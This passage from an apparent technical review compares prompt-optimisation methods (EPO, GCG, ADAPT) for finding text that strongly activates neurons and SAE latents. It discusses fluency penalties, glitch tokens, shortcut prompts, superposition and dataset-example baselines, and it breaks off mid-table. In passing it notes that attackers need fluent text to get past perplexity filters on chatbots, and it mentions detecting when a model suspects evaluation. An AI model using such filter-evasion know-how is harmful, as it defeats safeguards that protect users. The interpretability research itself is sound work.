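The comparison in ContextBench instead favors EPO. Its GCG is EPO with a population of one, so if each prompt had the same number of children, GCG tested only an eighth as many candidates per round. EPO also had more finished prompts to choose the best from. The ranking also depends on the score used, since GCG came out ahead in ContextBench when the score was the mean activation.

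Neither result shows that one of the methods is better in general. A fair comparison would give both the same number of candidates and separate starts, then report the results with and without a fluency filter. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest conclusion is that separate attempts are a good use of compute when only activation matters, and that GCG is unreliable when the prompt also has to be fluent. ADAPT and EPO-Inpainting also haven't been compared directly, although each scored highest in its own benchmark.

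### The case for a fluency penalty

GCG's higher activations are worth having only if people can learn something from its prompts. Thompson and colleagues wanted people to understand the feature, and they added the penalty because they expected a search for activation alone to produce gibberish. They also wanted to see how a model behaves on text only slightly outside its normal range, and a string of random fragments is much further outside it.

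Graham and colleagues argue that a fluent prompt is more likely to be interpretable and to represent a pattern that other texts share. If a sentence about a film star activates a latent, a researcher can write similar sentences and test them, but it is hard to know what would count as similar to gibberish. They also want fluent prompts for practical uses, such as finding out when a model suspects that it is being evaluated, which requires natural-looking inputs. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* claims only that GCG's senseless prompts are less useful for understanding what a network responds to.

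These arguments are reasonable, but none of the three works tested whether fluent prompts help people interpret a feature better. ContextBench collected human ratings, but only of how natural a sentence sounds.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the argument for fluency penalties carries over from attacks on chatbots, where the penalties first became popular. An attacker needs fluent text to get past filters that block high-perplexity strings, but a researcher studying a latent faces no such filter. An attacker also aims to produce a behaviour, which can be prompted in many ways, whereas a feature search directly targets one number inside the model and so has less need for an extra constraint to keep it on target.

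### Testing the penalty

Fluency could still help by steering the search away from poor local optima or by making its results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both possibilities. Adding a penalty to GCG, with λ between 0.3 and 9, did not improve the search, and higher penalties lowered the activations.

To test interpretability, they took the same 50 latents, mostly difficult ones from the last three layers, and added ten for which the search had beaten the best dataset example. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, saw three prompts for each latent in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with λ at 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the latent's dataset examples, an explanation written by the authors and the model's three likeliest next tokens after each prompt. They gave each prompt a rating from 1 to 5:

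1. The prompt has no recognisable pattern.
2. It is in the right general area but otherwise makes no sense.
3. The pattern is understandable with the explanation at hand, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clearly present but differs from the dataset examples, for instance by being in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and matches the examples.

The penalty did not noticeably change the distribution of GCG's ratings, apart from making extreme ratings slightly less common. Ratings were more closely related to activation. For GCG without a penalty, the correlation between the two was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Prompts with higher activation than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though the search did not favour readable text. The link between activation and rating was weaker among prompts below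 that level.

A prompt can be nonsense as a sentence and still contain the words that activate the neuron. One of the strongest prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for their layer-10 neuron has a cross-entropy of 8.16 nats, which is far from fluent, but it ends in "%). example," and most readers would notice the word "example".

Readers rated ADAPT's prompts clearly higher than those from either version of GCG. This doesn't settle the argument about fluency, because ADAPT also reaches higher activations than GCG, and either that or its late fluency penalty could explain the ratings. Running ADAPT without the penalty would show which of the two readers were responding to.

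A different task gives some further evidence against simple penalties. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a model write lists of numbers while following a hidden instruction to love a certain animal. They searched for the prompt that made those numbers most probable. The table shows each prompt's score for predicting the numbers (lower is better), the prompt's own cross-entropy, and how often it named the animal.

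| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | Nats per token | Named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 |
| The hidden instruction | 0.410 | 2.80 | – |

The penalty made GCG's text much more fluent but removed nearly all its improvement on the metrics, and the readable version was no more informative. SALVE, the method introduced in the paper, optimises a set of free vectors and then has the model put them into words, so its prompts were fluent without a penalty. The test involved recovering an instruction rather than activating a latent, but the result suggests that how a search arrives at fluent text may matter more than the text's final cross-entropy.

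### How far the ratings can be trusted

The finding that a penalty doesn't help interpretation rests mainly on tests at λ = 1, which may have been too small. Cardoso and colleagues used this value with raw activations, which tend to be large in the layers they used. When activations are large, a λ of 1 hardly restrains the search, so the penalised prompts would be nearly as garbled as the unpenalised ones, and similar ratings would be unsurprising. Graham and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing activations by the dataset maximum before the search. Ratings at λ = 9, or on rescaled activations, would have been a stronger test.

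The raters also had an explanation and a page of examples, so they only had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than discovering one. A researcher studying an unknown direction has neither, and may have more trouble picking the relevant words out of gibberish. The scale also favours agreement with the corpus, because a prompt that revealed a new aspect of a latent could score at most 4.

Prompt length probably also matters. A reader can spot the one or two tokens that fit among ten, but this is harder among 36, the prompt length in ContextBench. The study covers only one model, and the ten latents added for their high activations may have raised the correlation by widening the range. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Researchers often require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

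Even so, this is the only one of these studies in which people judged how well the prompts show what a latent responds to, and its results don't support the idea that unpenalised prompts are useless. Poor fluency is not a good reason to discard a short prompt that activates the latent more strongly than the best dataset example. A more demanding test would give one group of readers only fluent prompts and another only unpenalised ones, with no explanation or dataset examples. Each group would describe what it thinks the latent responds to, and the descriptions would be judged by how accurately they predict the latent's activation on new text.

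## Recognising and preventing degenerate prompts

Even a good search returns some degenerate prompts, which score well but reveal little about the feature. These prompts have several causes, and a remedy for one cause often doesn't fix another.

### Rare tokens, markup and mixed languages

Without a fluency penalty, a search accepts any token that raises the activation, even an odd one that raises it only slightly. The least fluent prompts on EPO's frontiers resemble the results of such a search, because their penalties are very small. For neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues list the prompt "Record Company) recwith discoursing pleapackage][^", with an activation of 6.22 and a perplexity of 9,698. The strongest prompt on that frontier, "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent", has an activation only 8% higher but a perplexity of about 156,500.

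A model that gave every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. Pythia's perplexity on the "OPLE COURT" prompt was higher than that, so it predicted the prompt worse than guessing uniformly at random would have. A perplexity larger than the vocabulary is a clear sign of a degenerate prompt, and the usual remedy is a stronger fluency penalty.

Some of the odd tokens may still be clues to what activates the neuron. Other prompts on the same frontier end in "In Chap", "organizationsPosted In" and "folkspackage.[^". The characters "[^" open a footnote reference in Markdown. Chapter headings, blog footers, footnotes and copyright notices often come where one part of a document ends and another begins, so the neuron may respond to such boundaries. This is a guess from one run, but a filter that removed all markup would have hidden the pattern.

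Other tokens are a problem because they rarely appeared in the model's training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens while developing a method that searches for prompts that produce a chosen completion. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same few tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", with no apparent connection to the clusters. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

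When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They tentatively suggest that the vocabulary came from web text that included Reddit threads, gaming logs and the back ends of online shops, while the models trained on more carefully selected text. A string could then get its own token but almost never occur in training.

If so, a feature's response to such a token is close to accidental. A corpus scan would rarely find the response, but a search over the whole vocabulary can. The search can avoid such results by banning these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins list 141 candidates for the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary. For another model, a program can flag tokens whose embeddings are unusually close to the average, though this won't catch all of them.

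Not every strange-looking word fragment belongs on the list. Rumbelow and Watkins set aside 241 tokens that merely confused ChatGPT, many of them parts of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty", so it had evidently learned which word the fragment belongs to.

*Prompts have evil twins* tested a much broader ban, excluding about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary because they didn't appear in an English corpus. The optimised prompts had fewer special characters, but they were not significantly better at reconstructing the 100 original prompts. An English-only ban could also remove real triggers such as "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example", which ends a garbled prompt that activates the layer-10 "for example" neuron at 7.64.

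### Repeated words

Some of the strongest prompts for the "quite" latent in Gemma mostly repeated that word, and the fluency penalty doesn't reliably prevent this.

Repetition is easy to see, but whether it makes a prompt degenerate depends on the latent. Another latent in the same SAE responds to any token that occurs several times in a row, so a string of repeats is an accurate result for that latent but a degenerate prompt for the first.

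To test whether a latent responds to a word such as "quite" or to repetition, the researcher can put the word in an ordinary sentence once, then twice, then four times. A latent for the word should activate on the first copy, while a latent for repetition should activate only on later copies, whichever word the researcher uses. If the latent appears to respond to the word itself, the researcher can run the search again, rejecting prompts that contain more than two copies of any token.

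### Tokens that match the target direction

One of the strongest prompts for the repetition latent contained "shenan", the start of "shenanigans", but didn't repeat it. The researchers, who had also studied latent 234, suspected that the search chose this token because the latent's direction strongly raises the token's logit, even though the token doesn't activate the latent. They noticed a similar fragment, "unwarran", in the prompts for a latent that responds to "Hmm".

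Their score, the dot product x · d of the residual stream with the latent's output vector, makes this possible. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding e, and each layer adds its output, so

x · d = e · d + (the sum of the layers' outputs) · d.

The first term depends only on the token. If the token's embedding points in the direction of d, this term gives the token an advantage in any context. Gemma uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to compute their logits. So, apart from scaling, the tokens whose logits d raises most also have the largest e · d.

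This failure shows up as a high dot product on a token where the SAE latent activates weakly or not at all. One matrix multiplication gives e · d for the whole vocabulary, so it is easy to check whether a suspicious token ranks near the top. A high rank alone doesn't confirm the failure, because the real trigger of a single-word latent may also rank high. Using the latent's pre-activation as the score avoids the mismatch between dot product and activation.

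### Shortcuts to a predicted word

When the target is the model's next word, a search can raise that word's logit without changing the meaning of the text in the intended way. Graham and colleagues found this with a story about a politician's healthcare plan, where the search was supposed to make economists find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the sentence makes "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

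In another story, EPO changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system. The simplest shortcut is to put the target word in the sentence. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand and counted cases of all three shortcuts.

| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning | Reversed the sense with a conjunction |
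|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

They also found one case in which GPT-4o inserted the target word. They conclude that most of the sentences contained no such shortcut. This is true across all the methods combined, but up to half of the EPO and GCG sentences could contain one.

EPO-Assist may insert the word less often because its helper, GPT-4o, isn't told what the target is. The sample is too small to be sure, because a gap as large as 8 to 2 would occur about 6% of the time even if the two methods were equally prone to this shortcut.

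Banning the target word removes the most common shortcut. The filter should check the decoded text, because a word split into two tokens can get past a list of banned tokens. It should also cover capitalised and plural forms. But if the target is short, matching on letters excludes many unrelated words. For example, a case-insensitive ban on "AI" would also exclude "said" and "again".

Banning a word often leads the search to the next closest one. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt that contained "dog", and one of their best prompts for that target was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". Whether "canine" is another shortcut depends on the purpose of the search. It is a poor result for someone looking for situations that involve dogs, but it shows that the model links the two words. Words with double meanings, such as "shingles", are harder to ban because a researcher would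 have to think of them in advance.

### Why unrelated text can activate a feature

Many of these failures come from a badly chosen score or a weak penalty. But unrelated text can also activate a feature because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each feature picks up a little of the others' activity, an effect called interference.

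Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value read along the direction of feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where h is the model's list of activations, aⱼ is the feature's own contribution and the sum covers every other feature i. Each of the others adds its activation aᵢ multiplied by the overlap between the two directions. Ordinary text activates few features at once, so the sum usually stays small. An optimised input can combine features in ways that ordinary data never does.

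The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√2304, or 1/48. Suppose 48 unrelated features each have an activation of 10 and an overlap with the target of either +1/48 or −1/48. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1.4 in size. If all the signs are positive, the total is 10, the same as if the target itself had an activation of 10. A search that keeps whatever raises the score will favour text that activates features with positive overlaps.

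Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can learn negative offsets that suppress small amounts of interference. The threshold of an SAE latent has a similar effect. In the example, a threshold of 3 would block the random total of 1.4 but not the coordinated total of 10. False activations can also build up as each layer passes them to the next, where new interference adds to them.

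This would explain why some strong prompts look like noise. Gorton and Lewis similarly argue that an attack on images can work through many features that are related to the target only because their directions overlap with it.

The evidence comes mostly from small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as a network began to store more features than it had dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best possible attack on their small networks from the overlaps alone. A gradient search found very similar attacks, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

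The effect was weaker in larger image classifiers with more dimensions. The overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference can create weak points on its own but may not be their only cause, though none of these experiments searched for text.

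There is also some evidence that interference isn't the main problem for strong text prompts. When Cardoso and colleagues had people rate prompts, those with the highest activations were the easiest to interpret, whereas interference should make them the hardest. Ten tokens may not give a search enough control to line up dozens of unrelated features, while the right word raises aⱼ directly. Interference is more likely at low activations, so a prompt is more suspect if its activation is well below that of the best dataset example.

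For SAE latents, the SAE itself is a further weak point. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted GCG to change a single token in a text. In most of their scenarios, such edits could manipulate the active latents without notably affecting the model's own activations. In one example, a single replacement doubled the overlap between a text's active latents and those of an unrelated text. A strange prompt that activates a latent may therefore result from a flaw in the SAE and reveal little about the model.

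### When a degenerate prompt is still informative

Graham and colleagues argue that shortcuts can be worth knowing about. If a latent that seemed to represent a concept activates strongly on a spelling pattern, that response is a real property of the latent. They separated informative shortcuts from useless ones by reading them, but give no precise rule for telling them apart.

A reasonable rule is to ask whether the prompt suggests a prediction about other text. The "shingles" sentence does, because if the medical sense of "rash" is responsible, other skin diseases should also make the word more likely in the story about the politician. The sentence doesn't show what makes a policy seem hasty, but it would be a useful warning to anyone planning to use the logit of "rash" to measure that.

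Similarly, "shenan" shows a problem with the dot-product score, and the "OPLE COURT" prompt suggests testing text from the ends of documents. If readers can't name any part of a prompt that should have the same effect elsewhere, they have nothing to test.

### Checks for a suspicious prompt

Token-by-token attribution is the best place to start because it takes little compute. It replaces each token in turn with other tokens and measures how much the activation falls. Thompson and colleagues used 32 replacements per token, so a 12-token prompt would take 384 forward passes, or about one second at the speed of their searches.

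The prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 remained a puzzling mixture, but attribution showed that only the last few tokens of each prompt mattered much.

Attribution can make a token look less important than it is in two ways. First, the replacements come from the same gradient shortlist as the search, so they are unusually likely to preserve the activation. A token may therefore look replaceable even if no ordinary word could replace it, which testing some random common words as well would reveal. Second, attribution changes only one token at a time. If a prompt contains "quite" six times, replacing one copy may have no effect, so all six will look unimportant.

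Optimised prompts often contain tokens that can be deleted without changing the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) used GCG to build 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation, then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. The last token could almost never be deleted.

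These leftover tokens probably result from the fixed prompt length, which forces the search to fill every position. Prompts longer than ten tokens only contained more useless tokens. Using shorter prompts or allowing deletions during the search should therefore prevent some of them.

A feature search needs a cutoff because an activation can fall gradually, whereas a continuation either stays the same or changes. For example, a program can repeatedly delete the token whose removal reduces the activation least, stopping before the activation falls below 90% of its original value. This takes fewer than 80 forward passes for a 12-token prompt.

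The next step is to paraphrase the remaining tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried replacing each one with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, but the number of substitutes varied widely, with a median of 15 and an average of 303. Tokens with many substitutes were fillers, whose positions had to be filled but could hold almost any token. Those with few were usually key tokens, and their substitutes tended to be close to the original in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran".

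People can find many of the key tokens by eye. Tokens that the four researchers marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. However, the researchers could see the continuation while marking tokens, and someone studying an unknown feature does not have that help.

If the key tokens are still unclear, it makes sense to rerun the search from several unrelated starting points. Tokens left over from the random start should differ between runs, while real triggers should recur. However, systematic errors can recur too. A token like "shenan" has the same advantage in every run, so finding it in five runs would be no better evidence that it is a real trigger than finding it in one.

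Banning the suspected word and searching again helps to show whether the feature responds to that word or to a broader concept. If the new prompts use related words and activate the feature almost as strongly, it probably represents something broader. If activation drops sharply in several runs, the feature probably depends on the word itself. One failed run isn't enough to show this, because the search may just have got stuck.

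The last and most important check is to test the suspected pattern in ordinary sentences. For the "quite" latent, a researcher could write ten pairs such as "The hotel was quite cheap" and "The hotel was fairly cheap". If the word made no difference, the "quite" version would have the higher activation in all ten pairs only about once in 1,000 tries. Some of the pairs should use the word in a different sense or position, to find where the pattern no longer holds.

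The size of the activation matters as well as its direction. If the sentences reach most of the optimised prompt's activation, the pattern explains the prompt well. If they reach only a tenth of it, the pattern may be real, but something else in the prompt accounts for most of its activation.

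## What optimised prompts reveal that dataset examples miss

A search is only worth running if it shows something about a feature that the dataset examples don't. Other researchers have often already scanned a corpus and published those examples. But a list of top examples can look convincing and still be misleading, and a reader who has only that list usually can't tell whether it is.

### One neuron with three meanings

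Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered the problem by using more than one corpus. They ran four corpora, 624,712 sentences in total, through BERT and treated each of the 768 numbers in the final layer's output for the marker token that opens every input as a neuron. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. For neuron 221, what these sentences had in common was quite different in three of the corpora.

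| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had read only the Quora sentences would have had good reason to call this a neuron for song titles.

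Other neurons also showed patterns that changed with the corpus, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The patterns were mostly real. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron or direction, and so held the sentences that activated it most, or was drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of those from random directions, but in only 14% of the random draws.

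Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by where BERT places sentences in activation space. Similar sentences are close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences from one dataset that lie furthest in a given direction therefore tend to be near each other, and they often share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a test that uses the whole range of activations. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups only 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have associations that hold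 across corpora, though such associations are much rarer than a single corpus suggests.

A search can move between these regions because it can use any token in the vocabulary. In principle, it could show whether questions about songs activate neuron 221 more than dated events do, though Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't try this. But a single run of EPO has much the same weakness as a single corpus, because the prompts it produces are usually similar to one another. Running it from unrelated starting points helps in the same way as adding more corpora.

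### What a list of top examples leaves out

Even when a corpus contains a trigger, the list of strongest examples shows it only if it ranks high enough. The dataset *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* contains the 64 strongest examples for every neuron in Pythia-12B. For neuron 0 in layer 0, all 64 reach the same activation, 2.48, on the token "Tri", which begins words like "Trips", "Triangle" and "Trio". If another token activated this neuron at 2.47, the list would not show that it did.

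A person or a chatbot can also misread a good list of dataset examples. Reading the list more carefully is enough to fix that, whereas a search can supply text that the corpus lacks or that ranked too low to make the list. Not all of the cases below show that the dataset examples were inadequate.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed comparison is for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, the "for example" neuron. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times and found prompts at 4 nats whose activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

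The table shows how some of the prompts with activations above 5 end.

| End of the prompt | Type | Activation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to a specific frequency, so for example" | Ordinary phrase | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "use the percent (so if" | Ordinary phrase | 6.52 | 4.95 |
| "primer of interest-specific.(i.e" | Ordinary phrase | 5.37 | 4.95 |
| "email-address Exsample" | Misspelling | 5.04 | 3.89 |
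| "Correspond with Source (For exampl," | Misspelling | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "the previous price (ie example, if" | Stacked phrases | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "any percentage omissions, example f.ie." | Stacked phrases | 7.43 | 8.02 |

The neuron also responds strongly to "exmaple" and to "exam" and "ple" on separate lines. Thompson and colleagues argue that finding "exmaple" in a corpus would require scanning a lot of text. But it is a common typo, so 500 million tokens probably contain it. The greater difficulty is reaching the top 64 examples, because the typo would have to activate the neuron more strongly than thousands of correctly spelled instances.

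The search found such variants partly because different runs got stuck in different local optima, which Thompson and colleagues note gives the results a mild natural variety. A perfect search would have returned the same best prompt 60 times.

The stacked phrases suggest how the neuron works. Thompson and colleagues think it detects several phrases separately and responds more strongly when more than one is present. In their summary, they report that "example f.ie." activates it more than "f. example", "f.ex." or "i.e", although the model has probably never seen that string.

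That seems right about the string. If its five tokens average about 8 nats each, as the prompt's tokens do, the string has a probability of roughly e⁻⁴⁰ at any given position. The expected number of occurrences in 500 million tokens is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The published activations only weakly support the idea that the phrases' effects add up. The prompt ending in "example f.ie." reaches 7.43, but one ending in the ordinary "so for example" reaches 7.34 and is far more fluent. The strongest prompt, at 10.16, ends in "%). example," and contains only one such phrase. The rest of the text also differs between prompts, so it isn't clear how much of each activation comes from the phrases. A better test would keep the opening fixed and compare "example", "i.e." and both.

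Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have supplied many of the same insights. Reading the corpus would presumably have shown that the neuron responds to examples. The search added the misspellings, the odd combinations and a higher maximum activation, which are more useful for working out the neuron's mechanism than for identifying what it responds to.

Neither list provides much information about activations below 5, where many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron. Anyone using the neuron as a detector for examples would need to know about these prompts, because a threshold of 3 would produce many false alarms.

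A higher maximum activation doesn't guarantee a better explanation. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the search also found prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than the best dataset example, but they didn't make the neuron any easier to explain.

### A test on random directions

Two neurons are too few to show how often a search does better than a corpus. Thompson and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 350 random directions as targets. EPO found stronger alignments than a scan of 100 million tokens when fluency didn't matter, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to be fluent enough to score below 6 nats.

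Random prompts did far worse than either. If their alignments followed a bell curve, it would take about 30 trillion random prompts to find one 7.5 standard deviations above the average (Thompson and colleagues say about one trillion). A run of EPO tests 76,800 candidates.

The 6-nat limit applied only to EPO. Thompson and colleagues exempted the corpus because its text is real by definition, which is reasonable if the question is which method finds the strongest realistic text. But some real text exceeds 6 nats, and rare strings may be overrepresented among the strongest examples, so the corpus scan had slightly more freedom than EPO. Repeating the search would have helped EPO, because its runs on the "example" neuron varied so much.

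A search may do better on the "example" neuron than on an arbitrary direction because the neuron responds to short phrases, which a program can misspell and combine in ways that people rarely do.

### Corrected descriptions of SAE latents

Most evidence that searches improve explanations of SAE latents consists of individual cases. Graham and colleagues describe a latent whose dataset examples suggest that it responds to recent celebrities. EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past, so the explanation "recent celebrities" was too narrow.

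The Neuronpedia description of the latent for the number "1" misled GPT-4o, while the EPO variants found prompts that pointed to the number. But the dataset examples may have been good. A chatbot wrote the description, and a more careful reader of the examples might have noticed the number without any search.

Descriptions based on the same corpus can differ a lot. Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of one latent in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini described it as responding to numeric values and references to measurements, while GPT-4.1-mini described it as responding to asterisks. Nearly all the tokens that the latent makes more likely contain an asterisk, which fits the second description, but a latent that promotes asterisks needn't be activated by them.

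*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing better descriptions, gives two more examples. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description didn't activate it. The new description named the programming language Dart and specific objects used in its code, and texts written from it activated the latent very strongly. The other latent's description was about third-person singular verbs, but the latent actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neither correction required an optimised prompt, so a bad description isn't enough reason to search for one.

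The researchers who studied latent 234 in GPT-2 also changed their interpretation of a Gemma latent after a search. They had thought it represented something being prohibited, but the optimised prompts were more about meetings. They showed results for 15 Gemma latents, chosen from their earlier research, and this was the only one whose interpretation changed. They also scored prompts with a dot product instead of the latent's activation, which could partly explain why the prompts were about meetings. Both interpretations still need to be tested on new text.

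Fifteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a single reversal among them suggests that dataset examples are usually enough to identify the subject. When a search disagrees with the examples, it is worth checking whether the corpus lacked the relevant text or a reader misinterpreted it. If a reader misinterpreted it, rereading the examples is much quicker than running more searches.

### Why the strongest text may not be typical

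A prompt that activates a feature more than anything in 500 million tokens is almost by definition unlike the text the model usually processes. Thompson and colleagues warn that optimised prompts can mislead when they don't represent how a feature normally works. Dataset examples are also extremes, so they have a milder form of the same problem.

Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which occur on about six tokens in every hundred. A response beyond the strongest of 500 million is much rarer than these activations that matter in ordinary use, and it may have a different cause. Related words might account for the common strong responses, while an odd combination of tokens produces the maximum.

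To learn what a feature contributes to ordinary predictions, a researcher should read examples from the middle of its activation range as well as those that activate it most strongly. Unusual inputs matter more when a model has many users. If a service processes a billion tokens a day, an input that occurs once per 500 million tokens will appear about twice a day, and some users will look for such inputs deliberately.

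Thompson and colleagues suggest searching for varied prompts, including some with less than maximal activation. They would particularly like a method that finds prompts activating the same feature through different parts of the model. This could show whether "for example" and "i.e." activate the "example" neuron by separate routes, which a collection of similar prompts can't. A simpler option would be to search from many different starting points for prompts that produce a chosen activation, such as 3. This would give some idea of what else activates the neuron, although it wouldn't show how common each kind of text is.

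### How the advantage shrinks with more text

The dataset examples that EPO beat in ContextBench probably came from only about 4.7 million tokens. Neuronpedia's scan for a latent in the newer Gemma 3 27B used 392,802 passages of 256 tokens, or about 100 million tokens in total.

The difference is especially important for rare latents. ContextBench includes latents active on as few as 0.001% of tokens. Such a latent would be active about 47 times in 4.7 million tokens, so its best dataset example would be the best of only those 47 or so. In 100 million tokens, it would be active about 1,000 times.

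For common features, extra text raises the maximum less. If a feature's values followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 million independent values would be about 5.6 standard deviations above average, and the highest of a billion about 6.0, so ten times as much text would add only about 0.4 standard deviations. But many features respond to a few specific subjects and are inactive on everything else. Their values don't follow a bell curve, and one more relevant document can raise the maximum a great deal.

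Adding more text also doesn't separate properties that always occur together, but a search can separate them by changing one. Cardoso and colleagues cite work showing that methods based on correlation can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Optimised prompts don't automatically avoid this problem, because a search on a random network would also return the text that activated the feature most, and readers might see a pattern in it. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a useful control.

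### The cost of searching and scanning

The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in these tests have 16,384 latents per layer. Running one search for each latent in a layer would take about 910 hours (38 days) on a single graphics card at 200 seconds per run, or about 364 hours at ADAPT's 80 seconds. Five runs per latent would take five times as long.

The post *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* ran 4 million segments of 128 tokens through the model and kept the 32 strongest examples for each of the model's 458,752 neurons. This took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card. Searching for one prompt per neuron, at 200 seconds each, would take about 2.9 years.

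The scan was less thorough than its 512 million tokens suggest, because it ranked segments only by the activation at the 96th token. It therefore considered only one position per segment, or 4 million in total, for each neuron's list. Recording the maximum over every position would give a stronger baseline with little extra model computation, though it would require many more comparisons.

In 12 hours, a program could run 216 searches of 200 seconds each, enough for about 43 features with five runs each. This is a rough guide, since the two times come from different models and graphics cards. Searching is probably faster for a few dozen features that nobody has scanned, but scanning is clearly faster for hundreds. If a public database already has the examples, reading them first takes almost no compute.

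A newly constructed direction has no public list of top examples, but finding them doesn't always require running the model over the dataset again. If a researcher saves a layer's activations once, finding the top examples for a new direction takes only one dot product per token. For 4.7 million tokens in Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the file would be about 22 GB per layer. Saving 100 million tokens would take about 460 GB per layer, which is manageable for one layer but not for all 26.

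It makes sense to read dataset examples from two or more corpora first, then search for optimised prompts if the examples support different explanations or are too few, or if the question concerns unusual text. The search should include several starting points unrelated to the current explanation.

### A fair test of a new explanation

Dataset examples might suggest that a latent responds to recent celebrities, while optimised prompts suggest that it responds to famous people of any period. Choosing between these explanations requires testing both on text that wasn't used to produce either, because a higher activation for one historical figure isn't enough to decide.

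Han and colleagues used two complementary tests, one of which measures how reliably a chatbot can write sentences that activate a latent when given only the latent's explanation. A sentence succeeds if its highest activation is more than half the highest activation among the latent's top ten dataset examples.

This test catches explanations that are wrong or far too broad, such as "third-person singular verbs" for the latent that responds to "Hates", but not explanations that are too narrow. If a chatbot were told to write about recent celebrities, its text would activate the celebrity latent almost every time, and the test wouldn't show that the latent also responds to Napoleon.

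In the second test, a language model uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation at each token of held-out passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The passages come from groups with high, medium and low activation. The score is the average correlation between the predicted and actual values. An explanation that leaves out part of what activates the latent should score lower, provided the passages include that part.

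To see how much this condition matters, suppose the latent activates at 8 on recent celebrities, 6 on historical figures and 0 on private individuals, and the held-out text contains two names of each kind.

| Names | Actual activation | Prediction from "recent celebrities" | Prediction from "famous people" |
|---|---|---|---|
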